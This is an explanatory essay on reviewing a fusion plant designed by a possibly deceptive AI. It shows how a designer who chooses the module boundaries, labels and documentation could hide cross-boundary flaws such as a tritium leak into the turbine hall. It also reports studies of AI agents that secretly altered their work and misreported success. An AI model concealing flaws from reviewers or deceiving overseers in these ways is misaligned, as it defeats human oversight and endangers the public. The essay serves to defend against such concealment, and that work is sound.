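# Who should draw the subsystem boundaries when reviewing a power plant designed by a possibly deceptive AI

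## The problem of reviewing a plant designed by an untrusted AI

In a design review, engineers check the plans for a large machine before anyone builds it. They look for mistakes, breaches of the safety rules and ways the machine could hurt people. A power plant is too big for one engineer to check, so the reviewers divide the plans into pieces and give each piece to a different person or team. Often they use the designer's own division of the plant into a magnet system, a cooling system and so on, since it comes with the plans.

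That shortcut does little harm if the designer is honest, but it may do a great deal if the designer is dishonest, because a designer who also chooses the subsystems can place a flaw where no reviewer sees all of it. AI systems are starting to do this kind of design work, and nobody can yet be sure that they are honest, so it matters who draws the boundaries.

Published AI work in fusion mostly concerns parts of a plant. Preliminary results in *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization with in-the-loop finite-element calculations* (2026) suggest that software can find competitive magnet coils without human supervision for a stellarator, a fusion machine that holds its fuel in place with twisted magnetic fields. The researchers leave the other components for later. Thea Energy (2026), a stellarator developer, has announced a computer model, built with AI tools,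 of its entire planned plant, so that its engineers can simulate the plant's operation before construction.

### Wentworth's fusion generator

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people actually want), describes a hypothetical case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works as advertised, its owner shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the owner never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and the model would have said so if asked. Other people eventually work this out, and by then nobody can withdraw the plans.

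The AI in this story does what its user requests, tells no lies, and would answer any further question truthfully, but the user doesn't know which question to ask. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. He thinks the problem grows with the AI's ability, because people get the most value from a powerful AI on problems too complicated for them, where they are also least likely to know what could go wrong. He would rather have designers deal with a danger once, as the makers of some table saws do with a blade that stops when it touches skin, than leave every user to deal with it every time.

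One reader objected in the comments that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle their tools, and that human checking could keep improving in the same way with AI's help. Another thought the story was about the spread of a dangerous technology, which could end badly even with a perfectly aligned AI. Both objections seem fair, but neither refutes the narrow point about the missing question. Another comment compared a complicated AI system to a cockpit full of switches, where the setting that extends the flaps also retracts the landing gear if some apparently unrelated switch is in the wrong position. Nobody can try every combination of switches, and the comparison fits a power plant better than the garage bomb does.

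### Adding deception

Two years later, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) took the argument further, and a commenter called Buck disagreed with Wentworth about where the danger lies. Buck thought that if an AI grabbed power without its operators noticing, the most obvious explanation would be that it had worked to stop them noticing. He suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of what it proposed. He argued that a capable model could answer that, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth replied that the question leaves room for effects that people would dislike but never notice, and that an AI far more capable than its overseers might not need to think about them at all.

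It is unsettled whether the main danger is a question nobody asked or deliberate concealment by the AI. A longer and better list of questions helps with the first but less with the second, because the AI that hid the flaw also writes the answers. The list may still help somewhat against concealment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which one model secretly altered its work, reported success, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked it pointed questions before sign-off. Most of the other models tested never acted covertly in that scenario, and because the researchers were looking for bad behaviour, their figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

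Outside such staged scenarios, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that the AI evaluation group METR began for a risk assessment in early 2026, lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 also involved deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

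Another commenter on johnswentworth's post, leogao, separated three possibilities that also apply to a plant. The AI may intend the harm and hide it. It may know of a harmful side effect and not care enough to mention it, which is close to the garage generator case. Or it may have missed the problem, as a human designer might. From here on, an *untrusted designer* is an AI that produced the design and may be hiding flaws in it on purpose. Reviewers can treat an AI as untrusted without proof of bad intent. They plan for the first possibility, and much of what they do will also catch flaws of the other two kinds.

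### What the designer controls

The untrusted designer controls every detail of the design, so a flaw can be anywhere in it. It also controls the documents, which include the drawings, the calculations and the argument that the plant is safe. These can mislead without saying anything false, since a safety analysis can be accurate about everything it covers and leave out the one case that matters. The designer also names the parts, and a part's name largely determines which specialist reviews it and what that specialist expects of it. For example, a pipe labeled "drain" will get a quicker look than one labeled "pressure relief". Finally, the designer controls the boundaries it proposes, meaning the list of pieces into which it has sorted the plant.

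The AI that designed the plant does not control physics, so a reviewer who runs an independent calculation or tests a real component gets a result that the AI cannot edit. Some fusion researchers already build their tools this way. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (2026), a language model directs the search for good plasma shapes, while a separate physics program with fixed rules does the calculations and decides which shapes to accept. This protection covers only what is calculated, so a program that computes magnetic fields will not detect a blocked drain.

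The designer also does not control the reviewers' questions. It can guess at and prepare for them, but it cannot stop a reviewer from asking something unusual.

Finally, the designer does not control the order of events, and this may be the reviewers' most useful advantage. They can specify what may pass between two subsystems before the designer starts on the details. They can also impose a *design freeze*, the point after which the designer cannot change the submitted files unnoticed, and only then choose which parts to examine closely. Because the designer must commit before the reviewers choose, it has to hide any flaw from every check they might make.

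All this assumes that the reviewers are honest, that they have some tools of their own, and that people rather than the AI keep the files.

### Why reviewers work in pieces

In June 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) accepted an early design for Athena, a laser fusion plant planned by Xcimer Energy of Denver. According to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval of Xcimer fusion power plant preconceptual design* (2026), the 724-page submission covered performance targets, economics, engineering requirements, safety and environmental analyses, and the technology the company still has to develop. This is only a "preconceptual" design for a plant that Xcimer hopes to run in the mid-2030s, and the documents for a finished design would be far longer.

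A plant design is long, and it also spans many fields. Nuclear News' *DOE approves Xcimer’s laser fusion power plant design* (2026) mentions a planned journal issue on Athena, with papers led by the company, by national laboratories that work on materials, molten salts, vacuum systems, tritium and fuel processing, and by universities that work on neutronics, the study of how neutrons move and interact with matter. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these fields, so even a reviewer with unlimited time would have to take a colleague's word for much of the plant.

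AI makes the imbalance worse because it speeds up writing more than checking. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a test in which an AI tool from Everstar turned an existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled fission reactor into text for a licence application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, which would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. At that pace, a document as long as Xcimer's would take about three and a half days.

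The AI in this test did not design anything, and the 208 pages were only one chapter of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert then checked the output for accuracy, gaps and consistency. The DOE's account gives the time spent on drafting but not on checking, which is the figure a reviewer would most want. An official of the nuclear regulator, quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, insisted that staff always validate what AI tools produce. That policy is sound while the volume stays manageable, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes overseers of AI agents who already receive output faster than they can meaningfully review it.

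Each page may also take longer to check. Reviewers of a human design can follow the designer's reasoning and compare the result with designs they know. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, warns that both methods fail when an AI produces a design that works but follows no recognisable pattern.

Reviewers usually take a design one subject at a time, as they did in an outside review of an AI-designed wind turbine foundation. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore turbine. The AI's design needed 8.1% less steel than a human design that had occupied more than 200 researchers and engineers for two years. They sent it to the China Classification Society, a certification body, whose expert panel replied with three rounds of questions. The first dealt with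 the overall rationale and stability, the second with strength and fatigue, and the third with the moorings and extreme conditions. The design passed at the conceptual level. The certifier supplied the checklist for the submission and the panel chose the subjects of its questions, so the AI had no say in how the review was divided. A wind turbine foundation is also far simpler than a fusion plant.

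### The example plant

The example throughout is an imagined fusion plant. An untrusted designer has submitted the design with its 25 components already sorted into five groups.

| Module | Components |
|---|---|
| Plasma chamber | vacuum vessel, first wall, divertor, heating system, plasma control |
| Magnets | coils, coil power supplies, quench protection, helium refrigerator, cryostat |
| Blanket and fuel | breeding blanket, blanket coolant loop, tritium extraction, tritium storage, fuel injection |
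| Power conversion | heat exchanger, turbine, condenser, thermal store, grid connection |
| Buildings | ventilation, electrical distribution, cooling water, remote handling, control room |

The plant runs on two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei combine into helium and release a neutron and energy (EPRI, 2020). Tritium is radioactive and very rare in nature, so the plant has to make its own.

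The reaction takes place in a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The vacuum vessel is the sealed chamber around the plasma, and the first wall is the surface facing the plasma. The heating system uses radio waves or particle beams to make the plasma hot enough for the reaction. The divertor is the exhaust through which helium and a lot of heat leave the chamber. Plasma control is the set of sensors and software that keeps the plasma in place.

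The superconducting coils make the magnetic field that holds the plasma off the walls. They carry enormous currents without resistance as long as they stay extremely cold. The helium refrigerator cools them, and the cryostat, a large insulating vessel, keeps warmth out. If part of a coil warms up and loses its superconductivity (a quench), the energy stored in the magnet can turn to heat in that spot. Quench protection detects the change and draws the energy off safely.

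The breeding blanket, a thick layer containing lithium, surrounds the chamber. It catches the neutrons, turns their energy into heat, shields the magnets and breeds new tritium from the lithium. In Xcimer's design, a flowing curtain of molten salt does much of this. The blanket coolant loop carries the heat away. Tritium extraction separates the tritium from the blanket material, tritium storage holds it, and fuel injection feeds it back into the plasma, often as frozen pellets.

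The power conversion side resembles that of a coal plant. The heat exchanger passes heat from the blanket coolant to water, the steam drives the turbine, and the condenser turns the steam back into water. The thermal store is a tank of hot material that keeps the turbine running when the plasma stops for a while. Remote handling, one of the building systems, uses robotic arms to replace parts too radioactive for people to approach.

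A *decomposition* is a way of dividing the whole plant into pieces for review. The table shows the designer's decomposition, whose pieces are called *modules*. A *block* is a piece of any decomposition that is assigned to one reviewer or team. The reviewers don't have to use the five modules as their blocks, though most people probably would because the table looks sensible.

An *interface* is whatever passes between two pieces, intended or not: matter, heat, force, current, radiation, signals or people. For example, the designer means heat to cross from the blanket coolant to the steam. Tritium can cross there too, because it is a form of hydrogen, which seeps through hot metal, but the drawing will not show it. If the turbine hall's ventilation cannot handle tritium, the plant has a *cross-boundary flaw*, which arises only from the combination of components in different modules. The coolant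 loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation might each pass their own review.

The building systems also connect the subsystems, though less visibly. Quench protection, tritium extraction and the control room all draw power from the same electrical distribution system, so one fault there could disable all three. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning that a single event disables several parts they had assumed would fail independently.

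A reviewer who can see every part of a flaw may still fail to recognise it. The *detection rate* is the chance that such a reviewer does recognise it. If the rate is 60% for the tritium leak, a reviewer whose block contains the coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation has a 60% chance of finding the leak. If no block contains all three, this rate does not apply, and the leak will be found only if somebody looks beyond their own block.

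## What a designer gains by drawing the module boundaries

A reviewer can see a whole flaw only if every component involved in it lies inside that reviewer's block. If one lies outside, the reviewer sees only part of the flaw, and that part may look normal. A flaw in a single component, such as a bad weld, always fits inside some block, so the boundaries can hide only flaws that involve two or more components.

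The detection rate applies only if S fits inside a block. Otherwise, the chance of discovery is zero in the calculations below. Reviewers may still look beyond a single block, but nobody has assigned them that work or can tell afterwards how much of it they did.

The example plant has 25 components, which make 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. A module of five components contains 10 pairs, so the designer's five modules contain 50. Reviewers who use those modules as their blocks never examine the other 250 pairs together. (For flaws that need three components the coverage is worse, at 50 combinations out of 2,300.)

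An honest designer using the same table would leave the same 250 pairs unexamined, but it would not be trying to hide flaws there. An untrusted designer can settle the table first and then look for a dangerous combination of components that spans modules, or start from the flaw and adjust the table until no module contains all of it. There are about 5 trillion ways to sort 25 components into five groups of five. Most would look absurd, but several components could reasonably go in more than one module. The heat exchanger, for example, has blanket coolant on one side and steam on the other. The example table puts it with the turbine, while *Activity assessment in water coolant loops and rooms* (Hattab, Narcisi and colleagues, 2025) models the equivalent part of DEMO, a planned European demonstration plant, together with the coolant pipes. Either choice is easy to defend, so a reviewer has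 no reason to ask why the designer made it.

### Tritium in the turbine hall

The tritium leak involves the blanket coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation, which belong to three different modules. Tijssen, in *Tritium permeation experiments; design choices and appropriateness to fusion application research*, describes how hydrogen gets through metal. Its molecules settle on the surface and split into atoms. The atoms dissolve, drift towards the side where there are fewer of them, pair up again and leave. When the drift is the slowest step and there is almost no hydrogen on the far side, the flow is

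J = A × P × √p / d

where A is the area of the metal, d its thickness, p the gas pressure on the near side and P the permeability, which rises with temperature. A good heat exchanger has a large area of thin, hot metal. So the features that please a heat engineer also let the tritium through.

A fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. At 1 gigawatt of fusion power a plant therefore burns about 1.8 milligrams of tritium a second, or roughly 150 grams a day. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) puts the yearly figure at 55.6 kilograms. (Fusion power here means heat. A plant that delivers 1 gigawatt of electricity burns about 160 kilograms a year, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026).)

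If a thousandth of the daily 150 grams gets into the steam and then into the air of the turbine hall, that is 0.15 grams a day, or about 5 × 10¹³ becquerels (radioactive decays per second). Hatano, Zhang and Hashizume, in *Wet-Chemical Methods for Fabrication of Tritium Permeation Barrier Coatings*, give the same figure for the daily tritium release of a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. It is 75 times the limit of about 2 milligrams a day that Tijssen quotes for DEMO's total emissions.

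The leak would be a trivial loss of fuel. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* assumes that a plant must breed 5% more tritium than it burns to cover decay and collection losses, and a leak of 0.1% would be too small to stand out within that margin. Tijssen quotes estimates of 1 to 50 grams of tritium a day passing from DEMO's blanket into its coolant, depending on the type of blanket, and only a small part of that would have to escape from the coolant to supply the leak.

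All three modules can pass review while this happens.

| Module | What the reviewer confirms | What the reviewer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket and fuel | Tritium in the coolant stays below its limit | The heat exchanger keeps the tritium in |
| Power conversion | The heat exchanger transfers enough heat and withstands the pressure | The coolant carries too little tritium to matter |
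| Buildings | The turbine hall meets the ventilation standard for a conventional building | The steam contains no tritium |

The designer has classed the turbine hall as conventional, so its ventilation blows air outside without removing tritium. This is a normal choice. Narcisi, Quartararo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Coolant Purification Strategies for Tritium Control*, note that most of DEMO's steam and turbine system stands in a non-nuclear building and that engineers usually design such a system as non-nuclear. French rules permit this only while the equipment holds little radioactivity. For one half-full water tank of 400 cubic metres, their threshold works out at about 3.7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of tritium. The example leak would reach that threshold in about ten minutes if all its tritium collected in the tank. Classing the hall as conventional therefore assumes that the heat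 exchanger lets very little tritium through, but the reviewer of the hall never sees the heat exchanger.

Honest engineers also overlook such routes. Taylor and Cortes (2013), in *Lessons learnt from ITER safety & licensing for DEMO*, drew on the licensing of ITER, a large fusion experiment. They found that earlier power plant studies had examined only one source of airborne releases in detail, leaks from the fuel equipment, whereas the ITER team identified four. They also advise designers to assess tritium that seeps into rooms without equipment to remove it, although they expect the amounts to be very small.

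The size of the leak depends heavily on the coolant. In a water-cooled plant, most of the tritium becomes part of the water, which doesn't pass through metal. Hattab and colleagues calculate that only about 0.02 milligrams a day would seep through DEMO's steam generators, even without a protective coating, and that ordinary water leaks matter far more. So the example plant needs a coolant such as helium. *Tritium permeation through helium-heated steam generators of ceramic breeder blankets for DEMO* (Fuetterer, Raepsaet and Proust, 1994) estimated that steel with an oxide film could keep the leak below 10 curies (about a milligram) a day. But swings in temperature or pressure can destroy the film, so an untrusted designer could increase the leak just by specifying operating conditions that the film doesn't survive.

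Fusion engineers know about this leak, and a competent reviewer would probably ask about it whatever the table looked like, so a capable designer would choose a combination that nobody has written papers about.

### Other ways to exploit the boundaries

The designer can also leave a component out of the table. The 25 components do not include compressed air, which many plants use to open and close valves. Suppose the valves that seal the tritium storage and the valves that control the cooling water both depend on it. No reviewer's block includes compressed air, so no flaw that involves it can fit inside a block. Each reviewer may reasonably assume that a colleague is checking it.

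A dull label, such as "drain" on a pressure relief pipe, lowers the detection rate. Parts that matter for safety can extend far from the component people associate with safety. At ITER, the first barrier against a radioactive release is the vacuum vessel, but the safety analysts assume that parts inside the vessel may fail, so the pipes that enter it belong to the barrier too. According to Taylor and Cortes, the barrier includes many tens of kilometres of pipes and ducts and hundreds of valves and windows, and ITER puts all of it in the highest safety class. In the example plant, an untrusted designer could list similar pipes under "cooling water" in the buildings module, where they would look like plumbing. If a thorough review has a detection rate of 60% and a quick one has 10%, a label that leads to a quick review removes most of the risk of discovery without the designer splitting anything.

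An oversized module has much the same effect. A module of 15 components contains 105 pairs, compared with 10 in a module of five, so a reviewer with the same number of hours has less than a tenth of the time for each pair. Counting the pairs inside modules can make this look like an improvement. If the designer put 21 components into one module and each of the other four into its own, 210 of the 300 pairs would be inside a module. That is four times as many as in the original table, but no reviewer could examine 210 pairs properly. The count measures coverage only if the modules are small enough to review.

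The designer can also rely on assumptions that no module guarantees, like those in the right-hand column of the table above. Ordinary ventilation is adequate if the steam contains no tritium, but no document guarantees that the steam is tritium-free. A reviewer who listed every assumption and looked for the module that guarantees it would find the gap quickly, provided the designer had written the assumption down. The designer can make this search harder by varying its wording, writing "secondary-side purity" in one document and "coolant chemistry within specification" in another.

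All of these also happen by accident in human projects, which makes them attractive to a dishonest designer. A reviewer who finds a shared service without an owner has found a problem worth fixing, but very little evidence about whether anyone intended it.

### The case for using the designer's modules

There is a serious argument that reviewers should use the designer's modules anyway. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links within each subsystem are strong while the links between subsystems are weak but not negligible. He imagined a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with rooms separated by walls that insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles in each room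 will have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ. The temperature evens out across the whole building only after several days. In the meantime, an observer can closely estimate the temperature of every cubicle with one thermometer per room.

Much of a power plant works like this. Someone who reviews the electrical grid connection needs to know how much power the turbine delivers, but not the shape of its blades. Simon also suggested that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can ignore nearly all the possible interactions. If he is right, leaving 250 pairs unexamined is much less serious than it sounds. Fuel injection and the condenser, for example, have little to do with each other, so a reviewer would mostly waste time by studying them together.

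Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index, to explain what makes one division better than another. The first version had a module for each processing step. In the second, which followed his preferred principle of *information hiding*, each module hid a design decision from the rest, and its interface revealed as little as possible about its inner workings. Changing how the program packed text into memory affected every module of the first version but only one module of the second. Parnas also judged, while admitting that this was subjective, that a reader could understand the first version only as a whole.

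The designer of a plant knows which decisions were difficult and which parts depend on them, and a good set of modules records that knowledge. Reviewers who discard the designer's modules have to rediscover it. They may also separate parts that can only be understood together, such as the coils and the quench protection.

Fettke and Reisig (2026) go further and treat modules as a source of trust. In *Trust by design*, they modelled a company's refund department as six modules. They proved a simple property of each module, of the form "if this happens, that will follow", and combined the six results into a proof that the department eventually accepts or rejects every claim. A module-by-module review can therefore establish a fact about the whole system, provided that someone states the fact in advance and the interfaces in the model include everything that passes between the modules. The second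 condition is harder to meet for a heat exchanger than for a refund department.

Invented numbers illustrate how strong the argument for efficiency is. Suppose that 60 of the plant's 300 pairs interact strongly and that 45 of these lie inside the designer's modules. If reviewers instead drew blocks of five components at random, each pair would have a one-in-six chance of landing in the same block, so the blocks would cover only 10 of the 60 on average. With a detection rate of 60%, the chances of finding a two-component flaw are as follows.

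| Kind of flaw | Designer's modules | Random blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake in one of the 60 interacting pairs | 45% | 10% |
| Flaw placed across a module boundary on purpose | 0% | 10% |

The designer's modules are far better for catching honest mistakes, and an untrusted designer will make some of those too. Random blocks are poor at everything, but if reviewers draw them after the design freeze, the designer cannot reduce the 10% to zero. Reviewers should do better than random blocks if they think about where to put the boundaries.

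### How far the case survives deception

Simon's argument depends on which links count as weak, and that depends on what the reviewer is worried about. A link that carries one part in a thousand of the tritium is negligible when calculating the fuel supply, but that amount is 75 times DEMO's emissions limit. A designer can sensibly divide the plant by its large flows of heat and power and still leave a small, dangerous flow between the modules. Simon wrote that an outline has no place for detailed relations between subparts of different parts, and that such information is likely to be lost.

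He also explained that nearly decomposable systems are easy to describe because the description can leave out interactions that are absent. An honest designer's drawing with no line between the coolant and the ventilation suggests that nothing important passes between them, but an untrusted designer may have left out a real link. An independent calculation would show whether the link exists, but someone has to think of checking for it.

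Simon also argued that complex systems evolve much faster when they can be built from stable intermediate parts, so the ones we find around us tend to have such parts. MIT teaching notes on his paper, *The architecture of complexity*, suggest that some recent systems were designed from scratch and have not yet been through that process. A new plant designed by an AI would not have been through it either. Even for older systems, Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of the paper, calls the assumption of near-decomposability a little optimistic, because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

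A designer can also aim for ease of review. The forum post *Things that can go wrong with decomposed modules* describes a hypothetical AI that plans bridges and a checker that rejects any plan it cannot check in time. The planner has a reason to write plans that the checker can read quickly, perhaps by including summaries or some completed calculations. The same incentive could easily lead to plans that fool the checker. The planner might learn how by trying plans on the checker and seeing which ones pass. The post does not show that a real system has done this with a power plant. But it suggests that a very convenient set of modules is weak evidence of honesty, and that reviewers should not let the designer submit one table of modules after another until they like one.

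Parnas's argument holds up better, partly because it does not particularly favour the designer's table. The five modules of the example plant roughly follow the path of energy from the plasma to the grid, much like his step-by-step version of the index program. He advised beginning instead with a list of difficult design decisions. How to confine tritium is surely one of them, and a module built around it would contain the coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation. He also pointed out that two different decompositions may describe the same finished system. The reviewers can therefore keep the designer's modules for finding ordinary mistakes and add blocks of their own without requiring any change to the plant.

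## Cases where reviewers followed the builder's own division

Nobody has yet reviewed a complete power plant designed by an AI, so the evidence about what reviewers miss comes from things that people designed. In each case below, reviewers divided the work as the builder had, or as it had long been divided. The problems in the nuclear cases were honest errors, as were probably most of those with the Boeing 737 MAX, but someone deliberately planted the flaw in the xz software.

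### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. Its new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed turn, then modified it to act at low speed too, which made it much more forceful. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it shortly after take-off, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

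The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After the crashes, the agency asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how the aircraft had been certified. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a certification review that was split up in several ways at once.

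One division was between new and old parts. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the maker of a modified aircraft must show only that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the change, meet the safety rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effect, with how systems fit together and with how people use them. The rule also did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft.

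Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The information was spread across documents that went to different groups, and Boeing did not update all the safety assessments as the function grew. A reviewer could therefore approve a description that was accurate only for an earlier, milder version of MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

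The flaw involved a sensor, a piece of software, a control surface and a crew who would have to work out quickly what was happening. The team questioned the FAA's standards for the crew's response, because a single failure can set off several alarms and startle the pilots. No block of the review covered all four together. That fits the argument about boundaries well, but the team knew where to look because there had already been two crashes. Its findings don't establish that reviewers with better blocks would have recognised the danger in 2016.

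Its main remedy was to evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including the people who fly and maintain it. The FAA tried something like this on the redesigned MCAS, using a board of experts who did not normally work on certifying the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board was not satisfied with an analysis that traced the effects of failed parts upward, and also wanted one that worked down from the functions of the whole aircraft. This was to check that Boeing had not missed dangerous combinations of failures in MCAS, the trim system and the spoilers (panels on the wings). The board accepted Boeing's final integrated safety assessment, dated August 2020.

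The same board followed up a smaller flaw of the same kind. A warning that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every aircraft, but it worked only on those with a separate cockpit indicator that airlines could buy as an option. Someone checking the warning and someone checking the list of options could each have found nothing wrong with their own part.

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about what MCAS could do. As a result, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. Boeing settled the case against it, but prosecutors later alleged that it had breached the settlement, and a judge rejected the plea deal that followed. In November 2025 the judge dismissed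 the charge at the government's request, after a new agreement that many of the victims' relatives opposed.

The FAA's division of work made the group that approved pilot training easier to mislead. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had grown, but that this group and key certification engineers said they did not. There is no good evidence that anyone at Boeing arranged the documents to keep them uninformed, but an untrusted designer could do so deliberately.

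### System interactions in US nuclear plants

One aircraft is weak evidence for a general claim. The nuclear industry offers many more cases, because US plants must report their mishaps to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Murphy, Casada and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory searched these reports on the NRC's behalf for *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources* (1985). They looked for *adverse system interactions*, in which trouble in one system had spread, or could spread, to another through a connection that nobody had anticipated or noticed, with bad results for safety. Most would count as cross-boundary flaws.

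The team screened more than 4,000 events, kept 235, and sorted those into 23 categories. The largest, with 34 events, covered interactions between a plant's normal and emergency power supplies. Others covered gas getting into pumps, fire sprinklers wetting safety equipment, and floods spreading through drains. In 149 of the 235 events, the interaction weakened duplicate safety equipment, so the backup was less independent than its designers believed.

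Murphy and colleagues list four reasons why experts doubted that plant reviews were complete. The first is that reviewers often examined each system separately instead of looking across the systems that work together. The others are the systems' complexity, designs that leave out some operating conditions, and poor communication between specialists.

In 1980, a tube failed in the cooler of an air compressor at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and compressed air leaked into one of two parallel sets of cooling-water pipes. The two sets shared a header, a large pipe that feeds several smaller ones, so the air also reached the second set and the plant lost all flow in that cooling system. This happened twice within three months. The compressor supplied air to instruments, so a reviewer of the cooling water would have had little reason to think about it. Compressed air is also the service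 missing from the fusion plant's table.

Drains caused an event at the Hatch plant in Georgia in 1982. A leaking valve released hot water and steam, which the floor drains collected as intended. But the drains had no valves to stop flow in the wrong direction, so steam came up in other parts of the building, including the room that housed a reactor cooling system. The heat set off the fire protection and exceeded the limits for electrical equipment there. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, a maintenance error turned on sprinklers whose spray disabled the motors of emergency cooling pumps that engineers had thought safe from water. (Calvert Cliffs also had a toilet that dripped on an electrical cabinet and caused a control rod to drop into the reactor.)

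A repair can create another interaction. At Millstone 2 in Connecticut in 1976, low voltage on the outside grid weakened several safety systems. The emergency supply did not take over because the power had not failed completely. The plant changed its voltage protection in response, but the change prevented the plant from energising the emergency buses, the conductors that distribute power to safety equipment. Reviewers who send a flaw back to an untrusted designer should therefore recheck more than the part that changed.

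The survey divides interactions into three classes according to how the trouble spreads. The last column gives possible equivalents in the fusion plant.

| Class | How the trouble spreads | Events | In the fusion plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Through a shared component, or a pipe, wire or other physical connection | 135 | One electrical fault stops quench protection and tritium extraction |
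| Spatial | Through a shared room, structure, drain or ventilation duct | 96 | A burst cooling-water pipe soaks the coil power supplies |
| Human-induced | A fault prompts an operator to do the wrong thing, or prevents the right thing | 4 | A false reading leads the control room to shut off the blanket coolant |

The small number in the last row is misleading. Murphy and colleagues point out that operators are most likely to make such errors under severe stress, and that the databases contained few reports from such situations. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident involved an interaction of this class.

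Spatial interactions are the hardest to see from a list of subsystems. A drawing of the coil power supplies shows where their current comes from, but it may not show which pipe runs above them. The NRC later concluded that spatial interactions might be the most significant class, because they can damage equipment beyond repair.

Of the 95 interactions that actually occurred, 79 came to light because something went wrong while the plant was running, and only 11 through routine maintenance or testing. The other 140 were potential events, in which the connection existed but nothing had yet triggered it. Manufacturers' notices and design checks revealed 97 of those, so people can find hidden connections on paper. The 140 is somewhat inflated, though, because the team counted a design problem once for every plant that had it.

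All of the plants in the survey had been through much the same kind of review, so nobody can calculate how many of the 235 interactions a different division would have caught. The survey also contains no deliberate flaws, because its definition of human-induced interactions excludes sabotage. It does show that honest engineers left many dangerous connections between systems.

### A test of search methods at Indian Point

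If reviewers cannot rely on a system-by-system check, they might search for interactions directly. The NRC tested this approach at Indian Point 3, a plant north of New York City. It gave two national laboratories essentially the same documents and asked each to use a different method to search selected systems for interactions. The plant's owners had already paid for a large study of its accident risks and a separate study of its system interactions.

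At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Youngblood, Hanan and colleagues used *fault trees*, which start with an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Their study, *Fault Tree Application to the Study of Systems Interactions at Indian Point 3*, found a previously undetected flaw. The plant had two pumps to inject water at low pressure after a large or medium-sized leak, and although each was on its own electrical bus, one dead battery could stop both.

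1. The leak triggers an emergency signal, which cuts off the normal supply that backs up the battery. The battery is now the only source of control power for the first pump's bus. If it is dead, the first pump won't start.
2. The turbine shuts down about 30 seconds later. The second pump's bus then has to switch from the plant's own generator to the outside grid, but the same battery controls that switch, so the bus loses power.
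3. An emergency diesel generator could supply the second bus. The plant's logic connects it automatically only if a neighbouring bus has lost power too, and the neighbouring bus is still working.
4. Both pumps therefore stay off unless an operator steps in.

Every step is reasonable on its own. For instance, shedding unneeded loads protects the emergency supply. The flaw comes from combining a battery, a load-shedding rule, a transfer switch and a diesel generator's logic. The plant's owner confirmed the finding and promptly changed the switching logic and some procedures.

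The Brookhaven team also estimated how often this would matter. It took the frequency of a medium-sized leak as 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the chance of a dead battery as 1.1 × 10⁻³, which gives

1.17 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

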